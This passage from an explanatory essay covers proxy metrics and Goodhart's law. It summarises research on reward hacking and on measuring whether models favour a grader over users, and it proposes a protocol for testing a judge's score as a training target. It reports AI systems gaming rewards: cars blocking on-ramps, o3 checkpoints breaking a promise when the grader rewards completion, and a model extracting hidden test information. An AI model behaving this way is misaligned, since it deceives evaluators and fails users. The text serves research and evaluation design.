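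Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that outcome and error are independent. When the two are jointly Gaussian and the outcome varies more than the error, stricter selection keeps improving the outcome even as the correlation among the selected cases approaches zero. They call this "benign". Model A is an example, and their formula gives the same 0.8 units of success per unit of score as before. In another case they constructed, the largest errors occur when the outcome is worst, so selection drives the outcome to its minimum.

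Results that treat optimisation as selection from a fixed distribution can't show whether manipulating the proxy improves the outcome. Models A and B have the same joint distribution of score and success, so these results are the same for both, although polishing replies helps only in Model B. To apply the results to training, an evaluator would need the distribution of score and success across the systems that training might produce, which a correlation across customers doesn't provide.

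### Reward hacking as a correlation that breaks

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, the system's behaviour before optimisation. A proxy reward is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy makes the true reward lower than under the base policy.

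In a traffic simulation, for example, the true reward is short total commuting time and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate when people drive normally. But when the simulated autonomous cars were trained to optimise speed, they learned to block the on-ramps, so the motorway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement:

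true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the new distribution of situations and actions is from the old one. The bound applies only if everything that happens under the new policy can also happen under the base policy. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.5 and χ² = 0.3, the true gain is at least 0.21. With the same r and proxy gain but χ² = 1, the lower bound is −0.125, so the outcome might have got worse.

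They tested a penalty based on this bound in five environments. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better).

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy optimised without a penalty | With a χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
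| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The penalty helped in all five, but these results are for the best of several penalty strengths. Finding the best one requires measuring the true reward, so the penalty doesn't remove the need to measure outcomes.

Other researchers have adopted the definition. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it in a proof. But the definition doesn't cover every proxy that fails as a target. Polishing replies in Model A wastes effort, but it isn't reward hacking by this definition because success doesn't fall.

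### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

A model trained against a grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, may learn to do what users want or to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behaviour is the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases by teaching a model that what users want conflicts with what the grader rewards.

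They make two copies of the model and train them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that the grader rewards a certain coding style and users prefer the alternative, and the other learns the reverse. If f is the style, the measure is

rate of f when the grader prefers f and users don't − rate of f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't.

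A positive difference means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents describe what each party prefers but not how any model behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. Documents about the grader alone would not be enough, because the model might infer that users want the same style and adopt it for their sake.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please. The exception was the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, since the original model already favoured the grader.

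They then examined four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader grew during training, while the differences between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The documents described a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, in which one rewarded task completion and the other rewarded honesty.

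| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. An evaluator who saw only the 9% figure would have overestimated its honesty elsewhere.

The method also distinguished models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding feature, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

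The o3 results come from a single training run, and the documents may have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, so a result near zero on a new model could mean that the model doesn't favour the grader or that the documents didn't work.

They cite other signs that recent models respond to graders. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. It had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in the same setup. Monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

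### Matching instead of correlation

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 conference talk, argues that evaluators should ask whether improvements in the proxy keep matching improvements in the outcome. Its example is the Watt governor. When a heavier load slows a steam engine, the governor opens a valve and lets in more steam, so supply adjusts to match demand.

Correlation can be misleading when a governor controls an engine's speed. If the governor works well, the speed hardly varies, so valve position and speed barely correlate even though the valve affects the speed.

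Optimising a proxy also uses feedback, because trainers change a system, read its score and keep the changes that raised it. According to the talk, this stops being useful when gains in the proxy no longer match gains in the outcome. Suppose the company starts from Model A and makes four updates, each of which shifts every customer's score and success by the same amounts:

| Version | Average score | Average success | Success gained per unit of score | Correlation across customers |
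|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.8 |

The correlation is the same within every version, so monitoring it would give no warning. The gain in success per unit of score shows that the third update did little for success and the fourth reduced it.

Users can also change in response to a system. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 recommendation algorithms for a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimated this drift, but its correlation with the true goal across algorithms was 0.8. The algorithm with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the true goal, while the best available scored 56,539. They don't consider such a simple simulation strong evidence about real systems, but it shows why a test on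 fixed data can miss a failure that appears once people use the system.

### A protocol for testing a target

The company could test its judge's score as a target as follows:

1. Use the training method, judge and data planned for the real system. A best-of-n test is not a substitute for testing reinforcement learning.
2. Save a version each time the average score rises by a fixed amount, such as a quarter of a standard deviation. Continue somewhat past the score the company hopes to reach, to see whether success starts to fall.
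3. Randomly assign customers to the starting version or one of the saved versions. Begin with small groups and the least optimised versions, in case later ones do harm.
4. Record whether customers' problems were still solved after 30 days. Neither the judge nor a similar model should produce this measure, and the training process must not use it.
5. For each step, divide the gain in success by the gain in score, and report a confidence interval.
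6. Stop according to a rule written down in advance.
7. Test the chosen version again on new customers before releasing it to everyone.

Testing several saved versions at the same time avoids waiting 30 days after every step. It also means that changes in the product or its customers affect all the versions alike.

The steps have to be large enough to measure. If about 60% of customers succeed and each version has 2,000 customers, the standard error of the difference between two versions is about 1.5 percentage points, so the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 38,000 customers per version. With fewer customers, the company could space the versions further apart or fit a curve through all of them.

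A reasonable rule would be to stop if success falls clearly below that of the starting version, or if two steps in a row raise the score but each raise success by less than 1 point. The second condition needs samples large enough to measure a 1-point gain. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one, and using a 0.5% level for each test reduces this to about 5%.

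The final test on new customers matters because the version with the highest measured success is probably ahead partly by chance. If ten equally good versions had 2,000 customers each, chance alone would give the top version a lead of about 1.7 points.

A model that can detect grading may behave differently during an evaluation, so the 30-day measure should come from ordinary use, with nothing in the conversation to suggest an evaluation. After release, the company can keep a small random group of customers on the starting version to see whether the benefit fades as customers adapt. If the company changes the judge or the training method, it should run the test again.
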